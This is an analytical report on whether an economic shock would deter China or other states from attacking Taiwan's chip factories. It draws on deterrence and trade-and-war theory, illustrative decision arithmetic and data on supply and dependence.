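# Would Attacks on Semiconductor Fabrication Plants Be Self-Deterring Through Economic Shock?

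## Chip factories, deterrence and the claim of self-deterrence

Semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, make computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A few companies run the most advanced fabs, most of which are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that the Chinese Communist Party regards as part of China and says it will take by force if necessary. Makers of phones, cars, data centres and weapons worldwide need the chips. Some analysts conclude that no government would destroy the fabs, because the economic shock would ruin the attacker along with everyone else. This restraint is called self-deterrence. Whether it would hold depends on what a fab needs to run, who would bear the loss, and what the attacker is trying to achieve.

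### What a fab does

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, describes chipmaking as a sequence of hundreds of tightly controlled steps. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away the unwanted material, implant charged atoms, heat the wafer, clean it and polish it flat. They then repeat the cycle for the next layer. Other plants, often owned by other firms, test the finished wafers, cut them into chips and package them.

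Engineers label each generation of the process with a figure in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and a smaller figure means a newer process. Leading-edge chips, at about three nanometres and below, go into smartphones and AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Only three companies make them. The McKinsey researchers place the chips commonly used in cars and industrial machines at 22 to 65 nanometres, and use "mature" only for chips of 90 nanometres and above, such as the simple controllers in home appliances. In looser use, "mature chip" covers both of these older groups, which many more manufacturers can make.

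A foundry makes chips that other companies design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, pioneered this business and is the world's largest foundry. It made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. Losing its plants would therefore affect hundreds of companies at once, most of which own no fab that could take over the work.

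### Why replacement takes years

Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service, reported in January 2026 that TSMC was spending $65 billion on its first three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, considers the popular figure of $20 billion for a new leading-edge fab far too low. He cites Terafab, a complex that Tesla and SpaceX plan in Texas, where SpaceX estimates that the initial phases alone will cost $55 billion. Terafab is a bigger project than a single ordinary fab, so the comparison is loose.

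The tools inside a chip plant cost far more than the building, which Quartz puts at 20 to 30 percent of the total cost. Most of the building's share goes to systems for air, exhaust and ultra-pure water. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and start at around $180 million each. ASML is a chokepoint, a supplier that a whole supply chain depends on and that nobody can replace quickly.

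Estimates of the time needed vary because they cover different stages of the work. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in April 2026 that a foundry needs two to three years to build a fab and one to two more to begin mass production, or three to five years in total, Focus Taiwan reported. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said five to seven years, but that includes developing a new generation of technology. A company rebuilding a fab for a process it already knew could skip that development. The McKinsey researchers report only 12 to 16 months from the start of construction to first output in Taiwan and mainland China, and typically more than 24 months in Europe and the United States. Their comparison centres on a fab for older 28-nanometre chips. It excludes design and permits, and it stops at initial production, well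 before full volume.

Three to five years is thus a fair estimate for building one leading-edge fab in peacetime. If several fabs were lost at once, their replacements would compete for the same machines and experienced engineers, and would probably take longer. TSMC has committed a total of $265 billion to Arizona, where construction is already under way, and each plant that opens there makes the world slightly less exposed to a loss in Taiwan. But the company is also building 13 fabs for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan, which does not spread the risk.

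### Why an undamaged fab can stop

Even an undamaged fab needs constant supplies from outside. TSMC's listed business risks include its dependence on electricity, water, skilled staff, raw materials that sometimes come from a single supplier, and equipment and servicing from a small number of firms. The company can survive short interruptions. Earthquakes in April 2024 and January 2025 cost it about NT$3 billion and NT$5.3 billion after insurance, together about 0.2% of its 2025 revenue of NT$3.8 trillion.

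A long break in foreign supplies would be a different matter. Hunter (2023), in *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*, recalls Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, saying "Nobody can control TSMC by force." This was because, he said, the company works in real-time connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from chemicals to spare parts and engineering software. The historian Chris Miller told Hunter much the same about all the fabs in Taiwan. Liu had an interest in saying so, since he was answering the suggestion that his company's success invites an invasion. Miller had no such interest, and TSMC's own list of risks supports both men's claims.

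The world could lose a fab's output in four general ways, which differ mainly in how long the loss would last. If the fab is physically destroyed, the loss lasts years. If power or water fails, it lasts as long as the outage, plus the time staff need to restart production. If foreign inputs stop arriving, the fab can run on its stocks for a while but then has to wait until trade resumes. If nobody can ship the chips out, the fab may work normally while its customers get nothing, and deliveries could resume soon after the route reopened.

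Chip supply can stop without any damage to a fab. China could cut off shipments with a blockade or with a quarantine, in which it would inspect traffic to and from Taiwan but stop short of a full blockade. Foreign governments could cut off the fabs' inputs through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or know-how abroad. An invading army could therefore avoid damaging the fabs and still lose their output.

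### Punishment, denial and self-deterrence

Deterring people means convincing them that they would lose more from an act than they would gain. In deterrence by punishment, someone threatens to punish them afterwards, as a shopkeeper does with a sign that promises to prosecute thieves. Deterrence by denial reduces their hope of success. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a driver who secures the car and leaves no valuables in it, so that a thief expects to fail or gain little and moves on.

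Self-deterrence occurs when an attacker holds back because the attack would also hurt the attacker, and it requires no threat or defence from the target. For example, someone who quarrels with a flatmate may decide not to wreck their shared boiler because both of them would lose hot water, even if the flatmate never learned who was responsible. In principle, then, self-deterrence can restrain even an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, whereas a threat of punishment is weak against someone nobody can identify. Some scholars use the term more narrowly, for people held back by imaginary dangers. The argument about fabs concerns real losses, although an attacker may misjudge them.

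Self-deterrence comes from the losses an attack would itself cause the attacker, not from punishment by other governments. If China attacked Taiwan, its factories would run short of Taiwanese chips, and its customers abroad would grow poorer and buy less. Sanctions, frozen assets and a naval response would be retaliation, which other governments would have to choose and which Beijing might hope to avoid. Estimates of what a Taiwan war would cost China often include both, but only the losses from the attack itself are evidence for self-deterrence.

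### The silicon shield

The best-known version of the argument comes from Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited the magazine *Electronic Business Asia*. Addison (2000) wrote in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that an attack would cut off much of the world's supply of computers and networking gear and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. He thought that China's president, Jiang Zemin, must understand this even if Chinese officers did not, because Jiang was an engineer and former electronics minister whose son was a partner in a Shanghai chip plant.

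However, the losses Addison named were American, Japanese and European. He expected China to be held back mostly by the United States, which would very probably fight to protect its supply of electronics, much as a US-led coalition had gone to war in 1991 with Kuwait's oil in mind. In the terms above, the original silicon shield was largely a theory of punishment and denial by a third party. In an essay for the industry website SemiWiki, Addison explained that his 2001 book had relied on American intervention, while his 2009 documentary made the self-deterrence argument that China would hold off because of the harm it would do to itself. Between the book and the documentary, Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to the mainland. The Taipei Times (2009) reported the new version, in which an attack would be "self-destructive", and quoted Andy Grove of the American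 chipmaker Intel, who had called the situation "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction."

Both meanings are still in use, so people often argue about different things. An opinion writer in the Taipei Times (2025) defined the shield as the belief that the world, and above all the United States, would rush to save Taiwan's chip industry. The writer called this a myth because Washington had wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945, long before its chips mattered. This objection has some merit against Addison's first version but does not affect the second, because China's own losses do not depend on what Washington wants.

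The second version, in its strongest form, is that Beijing would lose Taiwan's chips in any war over the island, even if no outside power fired a shot, and that Chinese leaders can work this out in advance. On this view, Chinese industry depends on those chips, and so do the foreign economies that buy Chinese goods. War would stop the fabs even if no one aimed at them. Capturing them would not help, because they cannot run without suppliers in countries that would refuse to serve the new owner.

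An opposite worry is that the fabs attract an attack. In Addison's documentary, Chih-Yuan Lu, the president of the Taiwanese chipmaker Macronix, compared the industry to jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself. The point about captured fabs partly answers this worry, since an invader would get little use out of them. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, rejects the idea of chips as a motive for invasion on those grounds, and adds that Beijing's wish for unification is older than the chip industry. It is equally skeptical that chips protect Taiwan. It argues that dependence on Taiwanese chips makes war more damaging for China without weakening Beijing's wish for unification, and that a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan would almost certainly bring an attack regardless of the harm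 to China.

### Four conditions

The self-deterrence claim is really several claims joined together, and it needs all of them:

1. The shock would be large.
2. Enough of it would fall on the attacker.
3. The attacker's leaders would foresee it and give it weight.
4. No cheaper route would reach the same aim.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A forecast that the world economy would shrink by trillions of dollars supports the first but leaves the second open, and Addison's 2000 article has this gap. The third depends on how leaders decide. They may get bad advice or expect a short war. They may also see the loss clearly and accept it for something they value more, as the Council on Foreign Relations expects Beijing to do if Taiwan declares independence.

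The fourth is easy to overlook. If a quarantine could force Taiwan into political talks with far smaller losses than an invasion would bring, fear of the chip shock might lead Beijing to choose the quarantine instead. The fabs would survive, and someone who looked only at them would conclude that self-deterrence had worked, even though China had still used coercion and perhaps got what it wanted.

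### Three decisions

The question of whether anyone would attack Taiwan's fabs can refer to three decisions. The first is Beijing's decision to start a war over Taiwan. The second is a decision by China or another government to strike the fabs once a war has begun. That government could be Taiwan's own, as in the "broken nest" proposal that McKinney made in 2021 and revisits in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), under which Taiwan would threaten to destroy its chipmaking machinery if China invaded. The third is a state's decision to strike fabs to slow a rival's progress in AI, without seeking control of Taiwan. This would extend the logic of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the rival's projects.

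The same shock can strongly discourage one of these decisions and barely affect another. In an invented example, China loses 10 units for each year without Taiwan's chips, and a war would close the fabs for two years. Starting the war would then lead to a loss of 20 units. If China also destroys the fabs during the fighting, and rebuilding takes four years once peace returns, the loss lasts six years and totals 60 units, 40 of them due to the strike. With these numbers, a government might well go to war and still take great care to spare the fabs.

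If Chinese planners instead expect foreign suppliers to boycott the captured fabs permanently, so that the plants never again produce anything for China, then the war alone causes the whole loss and destroying the fabs adds almost nothing to it. According to a CFR analysis, China will already have accepted the economic costs if it chooses force. An economic shock that failed to prevent the war would then do little to protect the fabs during it. The fabs' dependence on foreign suppliers, which makes capturing them pointless, therefore gives China more reason to avoid a war but less reason to spare the fabs once one has begun.

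A strike against a rival's AI would begin in peacetime, while the fabs are still running, so the attacker could not treat their output as already lost. It may still benefit from how the losses are distributed. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI servers as well as PCs, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue, compared with 22 percent for smartphones and 4 percent for cars. A state that export controls already bar from buying the best AI chips would lose few of them, while its rival would lose its main source. Such a state might find a limited strike tolerable even if it thought an invasion of Taiwan would be ruinous. It would still face a shortage of chips for its own phones and cars, and a slump among its customers abroad. If it could hold the rival back by sabotaging a single data centre, it could achieve its aim without bringing the economic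 shock on itself.

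## Theory: when an attacker's own losses would restrain it

Long before anyone applied the idea of self-deterrence to chip factories, scholars of international relations argued about it, usually under other names, when they debated whether trade prevents war. Much of that debate depends on what a government expects to lose by fighting and what it expects to keep by staying at peace.

### Trade as a reason to avoid war

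War usually interrupts trade between the two sides. The lost trade is an opportunity cost of fighting, so a government with more valuable trade has a stronger reason not to fight. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, traces the idea back to writers such as Norman Angell, who argued in 1910 that conquest does not pay when the victim is a trading partner. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Benjamin Fordham reviews a later book on the subject by the political scientist Dale Copeland. He points out that the restraint depends on the trade a government expects in the future, and that current trade is only a rough guide to it.

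The losses fall mostly on companies, which do not decide on war. Fordham points out that the losses have to reach the government in some way, perhaps through slower growth, weaker armed forces or the companies' own political influence. Some groups at home may even gain. A Chinese chipmaker, for example, might welcome the loss of its Taiwanese competitors.

### A rule for the decision

A simple rule helps to show what each theory changes. A government attacks if

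B − L − R > S

B is the value to the attacker of achieving its aim, multiplied by the chance of success. L is the attacker's loss from the chips that stop arriving because of the attack. R is the retaliation it expects, such as sanctions or a military response. S is the value of not attacking, which includes the chance of achieving the aim later or by means that involve smaller losses. S excludes the chips that would keep arriving in peacetime, because they are already included in L.

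The figures that follow are all invented, and their unit is arbitrary. Success is worth 140 and has a 50% chance, so B is 70. R is 25 and S is 15. As in the earlier example, the attacker loses 10 from a year without Taiwan's chips.

| Time without chips | L | B − L − R | B − L, if nobody retaliates | Decision when S is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 25 | 50 | Attacks either way |
| 4 years | 40 | 5 | 30 | Holds back only if it expects retaliation |
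| 6 years | 60 | −15 | 10 | Holds back either way |

If the attacker expects retaliation, it decides not to attack once L reaches 30, or three years without chips. If it expects none, L has to reach 55 for self-deterrence to be enough by itself. Between 30 and 55, it takes both the lost chips and the fear of retaliation to restrain the attacker. An observer who saw only that no attack came could not tell whether the lost chips alone would have prevented it.

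### Why captured factories are worth less

Brooks was answering the political scientist Peter Liberman, who had argued that a ruthless conqueror can suppress resistance and so still profit from occupying a modern industrial country. Brooks asked whether the economy would be worth having even if nobody resisted.

His main example is a car factory. An invader could once capture nearly everything needed to build a car by taking one country. If the engine now comes from one country, the body panels from another and the transmission from a third, the invader of the third country gets only a transmission plant. It must then build the missing factories, convert existing ones or buy the other parts abroad, all of which cost money. Selling the transmissions would also be hard, because foreign customers will look for another supplier if they fear damage to the plant, confiscation, disrupted transport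 and sanctions. The machines also lose much of their value without the workers who know how to run them.

Taiwan's fabs are close to an extreme case of this because they rely on many foreign suppliers. Brooks's argument lowers B in the rule, but only for an attacker that wants the fabs. It does little to restrain a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons, and nothing to restrain one that wants the fabs destroyed.

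The article's argument about joint technology development does apply to destruction. Companies in different countries increasingly develop technology together, as IBM, Siemens and Toshiba did when they agreed in 1992 to share the cost of a new chip. An attacker that destroys its own companies' foreign partners raises L, because it sets back its own technology and, in time, its military power.

Brooks confined his argument to the most economically advanced countries and thought that none of his reasons was decisive alone. He also had almost no cases to test it on. The nearest was the Soviet occupation of Eastern Europe, a region much less economically advanced than the West. In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten later looked for a similar effect in past international crises.

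### When dependence makes war more likely

Trade can also make war more likely. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on Copeland's book, sets out the realist view that dependence is a weakness, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Copeland argues that both effects are real and that which one prevails depends on leaders' expectations. Dependence restrains leaders while they expect trade to stay open, but once they expect a cut-off, they may choose to fight before it weakens them.

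Copeland's reply to McAllister and colleagues uses a small calculation to show how much a dependent state has to lose. A country produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85, because the country has come to rely on goods it can no longer get. Its dependence is therefore 25, the 10 it had gained plus the 15 by which it falls below its old level. Counting only the gains from trade would give 10. Dependence on chips is easy to underestimate in the same way, because an economy that once managed without them cannot simply return to how it worked before.

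L is smaller if the attacker expects to be cut off from chips anyway. The attacker who faced six years without chips held back because it stood to lose 60. Suppose it now believes that Washington will end its access in a year whatever it does. By attacking, it would then lose only one year of chips, or 10. B − L − R rises to 35, and it attacks. This attacker now has little stake in the fabs, even though they are as important to the world economy as before.

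Copeland's *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) applies the theory to Taiwan. He thinks China's need for Taiwanese chips restrains it, but he compares a possible cut-off of those chips to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. He also reports that a prominent Chinese economist said in June 2022 that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

The comparison with oil is imperfect. Japan could hope to pump oil from the fields it captured, but captured fabs would stop without foreign supplies, as Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace*. A cut-off would therefore remove a reason for peace without making the fabs worth seizing. It could still make war more likely if Beijing wanted Taiwan for other reasons or wrongly believed it could run the plants.

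Copeland recommended that Washington assure China of continued access to Taiwanese chips, though not to the most sophisticated machines for making them. The Biden administration later imposed broad export controls. Pham and Scholten think these have pushed China to replace its foreign suppliers, so that it would lose less in a war. The Trump administration has relaxed some of the restrictions, and in January 2026 it eased licensing for Nvidia's H200 AI chip. Given these changes, Chinese leaders have little basis for a firm expectation about their future access to chips.

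### Unequal dependence as leverage

In Copeland's calculation, the trading partner would lose less if trade stopped. Its output would fall by 12, from 107 to 95, compared with a loss of 25 for the other country, so it can threaten to end trade more convincingly. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who pioneered the study of interdependence in the 1970s, treated such inequality as a source of power. A state that can get a good it needs from only one other state is open to pressure. But they expected these inequalities to shrink as new connections formed. Nye later argued that entanglement between economies discourages cyberattacks because states hesitate to launch attacks that may also damage themselves, which amounts to self-deterrence.

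Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue instead that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, users benefit from being where other users are, and the best-connected members learn fastest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

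A state also needs domestic institutions that allow it to order other countries cut off. In one of two case studies, the United States and its allies could both collect information from the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments and cut countries off from it. In the other, the United States could collect information from the internet's hubs but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off.

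Neither case study concerns chips, but the chip industry fits the description. Companies seeking efficiency made TSMC and ASML into hubs, and governments then discovered that they could exploit those hubs. The United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to join it in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes how other countries have begun to treat the United States the same way. China, for example, has restricted exports of rare earth metals.

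When two sides depend on each other unequally, a very large shock may hardly restrain the side that depends less, and the imbalance may even embolden it. Copeland thinks this contributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European Union (EU) relied on Russia for about 40 percent of its natural gas, and Vladimir Putin expected the EU to put up with the war.

Destroying a hub is also different from closing it. A government that withholds chips can offer to resume sales in return for a concession only while the fabs still exist. Destroying them would therefore take a means of pressure away from the states that control access to them. A state under that pressure would lose the chips it still receives, but it might see the end of the pressure as partial compensation.

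### Losses that war has already caused

The rule so far concerns the decision to start a war. Once fighting has begun, only the losses the attacker can still avoid give it a reason to spare the fabs. In the earlier example, where destroying the fabs lengthened the interruption from two years to six, those losses came to 40 of the 60 units. An attacker that puts the military value of destroying the fabs at 15 units, and expects no further retaliation for doing so, spares them.

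If sanctions and closed sea lanes would keep the chips away for five years even with the fabs intact, destroying the fabs adds only one year to the attacker's losses, or 10. This is less than 15, so it strikes. It would do the same whenever it expected the interruption to last more than four and a half years without a strike. The total loss after a strike is 60 in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that total could not show whether the fabs would be safe in a war.

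A long embargo does help prevent the war itself. Its three additional years cost the attacker 30, which counts toward R because foreign governments choose to impose the embargo. R rises to 55, so B − L − R falls to −5, well below 15.

All this assumes that war stops trade, but *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* (Grinberg 2026) shows that it often does not. Governments let goods go to an enemy if they expect the war to end before the goods can strengthen the enemy's forces. They also keep trading when stopping would do lasting damage to one of their own important industries. During the First World War, Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile industry needed them. More recently, American chips kept reaching Russian firms through Turkey after Washington blocked their export.

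If half of the usual chips still reached the attacker during a two-year war, it would lose 10 instead of 20 from the war, and destroying the fabs would add a loss of 50 instead of 40. Wartime trade therefore reduces the attacker's losses from starting a war but gives it more reason to spare the fabs. There might be little such trade in a war over Taiwan. Grinberg expects states that are fighting for survival to stop trading even in essential goods. Taiwan would be fighting for survival, and its chips could not leave if its ports and airports were closed.

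### When the rival loses more

L measures only the attacker's loss, but a government may also care how its rival fares. Brooks judged conquest by whether it adds to the conqueror's relative power and set aside its effect on consumers. Copeland imagines a state that loses its trade and needs five years to climb back to 100, while its competitors reach 115, 120 and 130. In *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), a stronger state may try to hold back a weaker one's growth because it fears for its own security, and the weaker state may then prefer war.

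To include this, let D be the rival's loss and w the weight that the attacker gives it. The attacker now strikes if

B − L − R + wD > S

An attacker with a weight of 0 does not care what happens to the rival, while one with a weight of 1 would accept one unit of harm to itself to inflict one on the rival. B must exclude any value the attacker puts on the rival's loss, or the sum would count it twice.

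An attacker facing six years without chips would lose 30 more than it gained by attacking. It would still attack if it put enough weight on its rival's losses. That weight would have to exceed 0.3 if the rival stood to lose 100, or 0.5 if the rival stood to lose only 60, the same as the attacker.

A strike to slow a rival's AI may have no other aim. B is then zero, and the rival's loss of 100 has to justify the attack by itself. An attacker that would lose 60 needs to put a weight above 1 on the rival's loss, which means caring more about hurting its rival than about protecting its own economy. But if export controls already keep the best chips from the attacker, it might lose only 20, and a weight above 0.6 would be enough.

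The prospect of retaliation makes a strike less attractive, since a rival that loses more will probably hit back harder. If each unit of the rival's loss added 0.2 to R, the required weight would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. A government that cares about its rank among all the powers has a further reason for restraint, because two rivals that damage each other may let a third take the lead.

### How leaders judge the loss

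The rule assumes that leaders forecast well, weigh future losses as heavily as present ones and will trade off any aim against any loss. Copeland similarly assumes that leaders are rational, do not discount the future and care only about their country's security. He defends these assumptions as a way to build a clear theory, and relaxes them where a historical case requires it. Anyone predicting what a particular government will do has to ask whether these assumptions hold for it.

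Leaders act on the losses they expect. An attacker that expects two years without chips goes ahead, and cannot undo its mistake if the interruption lasts four. Copeland thinks that Putin misjudged the cost in 2022 by underestimating how fiercely Europe would respond. A common belief that Russia would win within weeks added to his confidence. A leader whose advisers are afraid to bring bad news may likewise be given a low figure for L, whatever economists abroad have published.

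The chip loss would also be spread over years. If leaders give each year's loss 80 percent of the weight they give the previous year's, the six-year total of 60 counts as about 37, which is still enough to restrain them. At 70 percent it counts as about 29, just below the threshold of 30, and they attack. Patrick Shea, another of Copeland's reviewers, objected that a theory about the future should allow for such impatience, and Pham and Scholten consider foreign policymakers as prone to it as other people. Impatience does not always make war more likely, because it would also reduce B if the benefits of taking Taiwan came slowly.

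Some leaders may value territory, national status or their own survival so highly that no likely loss of output would stop them. If B were 200, the attacker would hold back only if it expected more than sixteen years without chips. Fordham cites the Japanese leaders of 1941, who cared so much about their country's standing as a great power that they began a war many of them thought they would probably lose. Political assassinations had helped put such uncompromising men in charge.

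S can also fall. If Taiwan declared independence and China's leaders feared they would lose power by doing nothing, S might be −40. An attack worth −15 would then look better.

Large losses can still restrain leaders who have no exact figure for them. Suppose leaders see a three-in-four chance of getting the chips back in two years and a one-in-four chance of waiting six. The expected loss is 30, the point at which the decision flips. So even leaders who think a short interruption is much more likely have reason to hesitate, and those who fear the worst case will hold back. Losses also deter more when they are easy to see. A leader can dismiss an economic model more easily than a warning from the country's own phone makers that they will run out of chips.

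Beijing's conduct in August 2022 gives this reply some support. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China held large military exercises and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm goods, but Copeland notes that it carefully left the chip trade alone. This restraint required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with unification at stake. But cautious leaders can keep the peace without abandoning unification if they decide, each time they consider an attack, that it would be better to wait. A large L can keep leading them to that decision for as long as they believe that delay does not hurt their prospects.

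## Trade and capacity data: who depends on Taiwan's chip factories

How much an attacker would lose in a war over Taiwan depends on how many of its chips come from the island and how soon it could get them elsewhere. Published figures differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

### Taiwan's share of production

Many writers put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at over 90 percent. In about 2022, Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, used a figure of 92 percent from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body. The figure is Taiwan's share of 2019 capacity for making logic chips, which process data, at under 10 nanometres.

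In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics instead used 62 percent, which is also a share of capacity for leading-edge logic chips, but as of 2024. Much of the gap probably reflects the five years between the two counts. At first only TSMC and Samsung could make such chips in quantity, and Intel has since joined them. The two studies may also have defined "leading-edge" differently.

The 92 percent figure is therefore out of date. But the 62 percent figure can make Taiwan look easier to replace than it is, because capacity counts include rival plants in full, even those that waste many wafers. Samsung's chips were as sophisticated as TSMC's in 2022, according to Defense Priorities, but the company struggled to make enough of them reliably. Some customers also have no alternative. Bloomberg's analysts describe Taiwan as the only production centre for the processes the iPhone depends on.

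Taiwan has a smaller share of the capacity for less-advanced, or mature, chips. Its share is 31 percent, about the same as China's 32 percent.

TSMC looks even stronger when measured by revenue. It took a record 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and China's largest foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), third with 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Foundry revenue gives extra weight to expensive chips and leaves out the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves.

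Some of the best-known claims confuse these measures. Collins and Erickson wrote in *Silicon Hegemon* (2023) that Taiwan produces 60 percent of the world's semiconductors, a figure much closer to its share of the foundry business than to its share of all chipmaking. The industry analyst Claus Aasholm puts Taiwan's share of all chip capacity at 22 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*.

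| What the figure measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's share of capacity for logic chips under 10 nanometres, 2019 | 92% | Defense Priorities |
| Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic capacity, 2024 | 62% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Taiwan's share of less-advanced chip capacity, 2024 | 31% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Taiwan's share of all chip capacity, Aasholm's estimate | 22% | Tom's Hardware |
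| TSMC's share of world foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 72.5% | Focus Taiwan |

### Who buys the chips

China bought 53.8 percent of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, according to ISDP (2025), a think tank in Stockholm. But TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) attributes only 9 percent of the company's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to China, and 74 percent to North America.

The two figures are compatible because trade statistics record where a shipment goes, while TSMC assigns its revenue mainly by where the customer has its headquarters. If Apple designs a processor and has it shipped to a factory in China, customs officers record an export to China and TSMC records an American sale.

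The 53.8 percent figure overstates China's stake because many of those chips leave China again inside phones and computers for foreign buyers, although Chinese factories would still lose the work of assembling them. The 9 percent figure understates it. Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor buy most of their processors from Qualcomm, an American company, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese one. TSMC makes most of those chips but does not record any of these purchases as Chinese in its accounts.

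American companies depend on Taiwan more directly. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales without TSMC's advanced processes. They expect PC revenue to fall less, by 30 to 40 percent, because Intel supplies over 70 percent of PC processors and could fill part of the gap. AI companies have far fewer alternatives, because TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips as well as the ones that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have designed to reduce their reliance on Nvidia.

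Carmakers worldwide get about 18 percent of their chips from Taiwan. This dependence puts up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026. Analysts expect that number to fall to about 1 million in 2030 as new plants open in the United States and Europe.

### What a captured fab would still need

TSMC relies on foreign suppliers for much more than ASML's lithography machines from the Netherlands. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings that take the printed pattern) and many of the specialty chemicals. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make other essential equipment, and the chip designs depend on American or British software.

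The 2021 industry study identified at least 50 points in the supply chain where production is concentrated in one region. Most are in the United States or countries allied with it. Defense Priorities concluded that China could not keep captured fabs running if those governments cut off their supplies, and that even a fab that kept running would soon fall behind foreign competitors. In 2021 a commission that advises the US Congress on China reached a similar conclusion and added that damage from the fighting would make the fabs unusable at first.

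China also supplies rare earths that TSMC needs. In October 2026 the company began exploring equipment with fewer rare-earth components because it feared disruption from Chinese export restrictions, according to a Reuters report cited in Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Its talks with equipment makers were still preliminary. After a conquest China could supply the rare earths itself, but it would still lack the other supplies TSMC needs.

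It would also need the staff. Collins and Erickson point out that it is much easier to stop people from doing something than to make them do it well. Engineers who resented their new employer might refuse to work, or work without the precision that made TSMC successful. Many executives are American citizens or have children who are, and the disappearance of prominent businesspeople in China would make them even more reluctant to cooperate.

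None of these sources gives an estimate of how many months a captured fab could run. Stocks of materials would help for a while, and Chinese suppliers are improving. The argument is strongest for leading-edge fabs. China already operates many plants for mature chips and could probably keep a captured mature-chip fab running longer, though much of the equipment in its own plants is also foreign.

If the fabs could never run again, China would lose only part of what it might gain from conquest. In the earlier invented example, success was worth 140 units and had a 50% chance. If 10 of those units came from the fabs' future output, knowing they would never run again would lower the expected gain, B, from 70 to 65. An attacker in the example who expected two years without chips would still go ahead.

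### Is China's stake shrinking?

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025) that American policy has weakened China's reason to leave Taiwan alone. Washington began restricting chip sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020. Chinese companies responded by learning to manage with SMIC's factories, Huawei's Ascend AI chips and models that need less computing power. Meanwhile the American AI industry came to depend completely on TSMC.

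In the rule's terms, the attacker's own loss, L, has fallen and its rival's loss, D, has risen. Thompson also thinks the controls affect timing. Waiting has made sense for China because its military position improves each year. But waiting becomes less attractive if the United States seems close to AI of real military value while China is cut off from the chips. That lowers S, the value of not attacking, which favours an attack, as do the changes in L and D.

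He also argues that Intel is only a few years behind TSMC at the leading edge but long ago abandoned the fabs that made the older, simpler chips in cars and refrigerators. He thinks losing Taiwan's supply of those chips would be especially hard on the United States, and that the more of them China makes for itself, the more reason it has to target TSMC. Bloomberg's analysts disagree about cars because they think other countries could replace mature chips more easily than the most advanced ones.

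If China keeps exporting chips from its own plants, foreign buyers can turn to Chinese suppliers. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, China stops exporting, and the rest of the world loses China's 32 percent of mature capacity as well as Taiwan's 31 percent. Thompson's worry is justified in that case.

Aasholm asks whether China might prefer destroying the fabs to capturing them. In a scenario he does not present as a forecast, war also eliminates the chip capacity of South Korea, which has 28 percent of the world total, compared with China's 12 percent. He says China's share would then rise to about a third and China would become the leading supplier of electronics. By his figures, however, the share would be 24 percent, because China would have 12 of the remaining 50 percentage points. If only Taiwan's plants were lost, it would be 15 percent. A larger share of a much smaller total would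 not give Chinese factories any more chips, although it could matter to a government that cares mainly about its rank.

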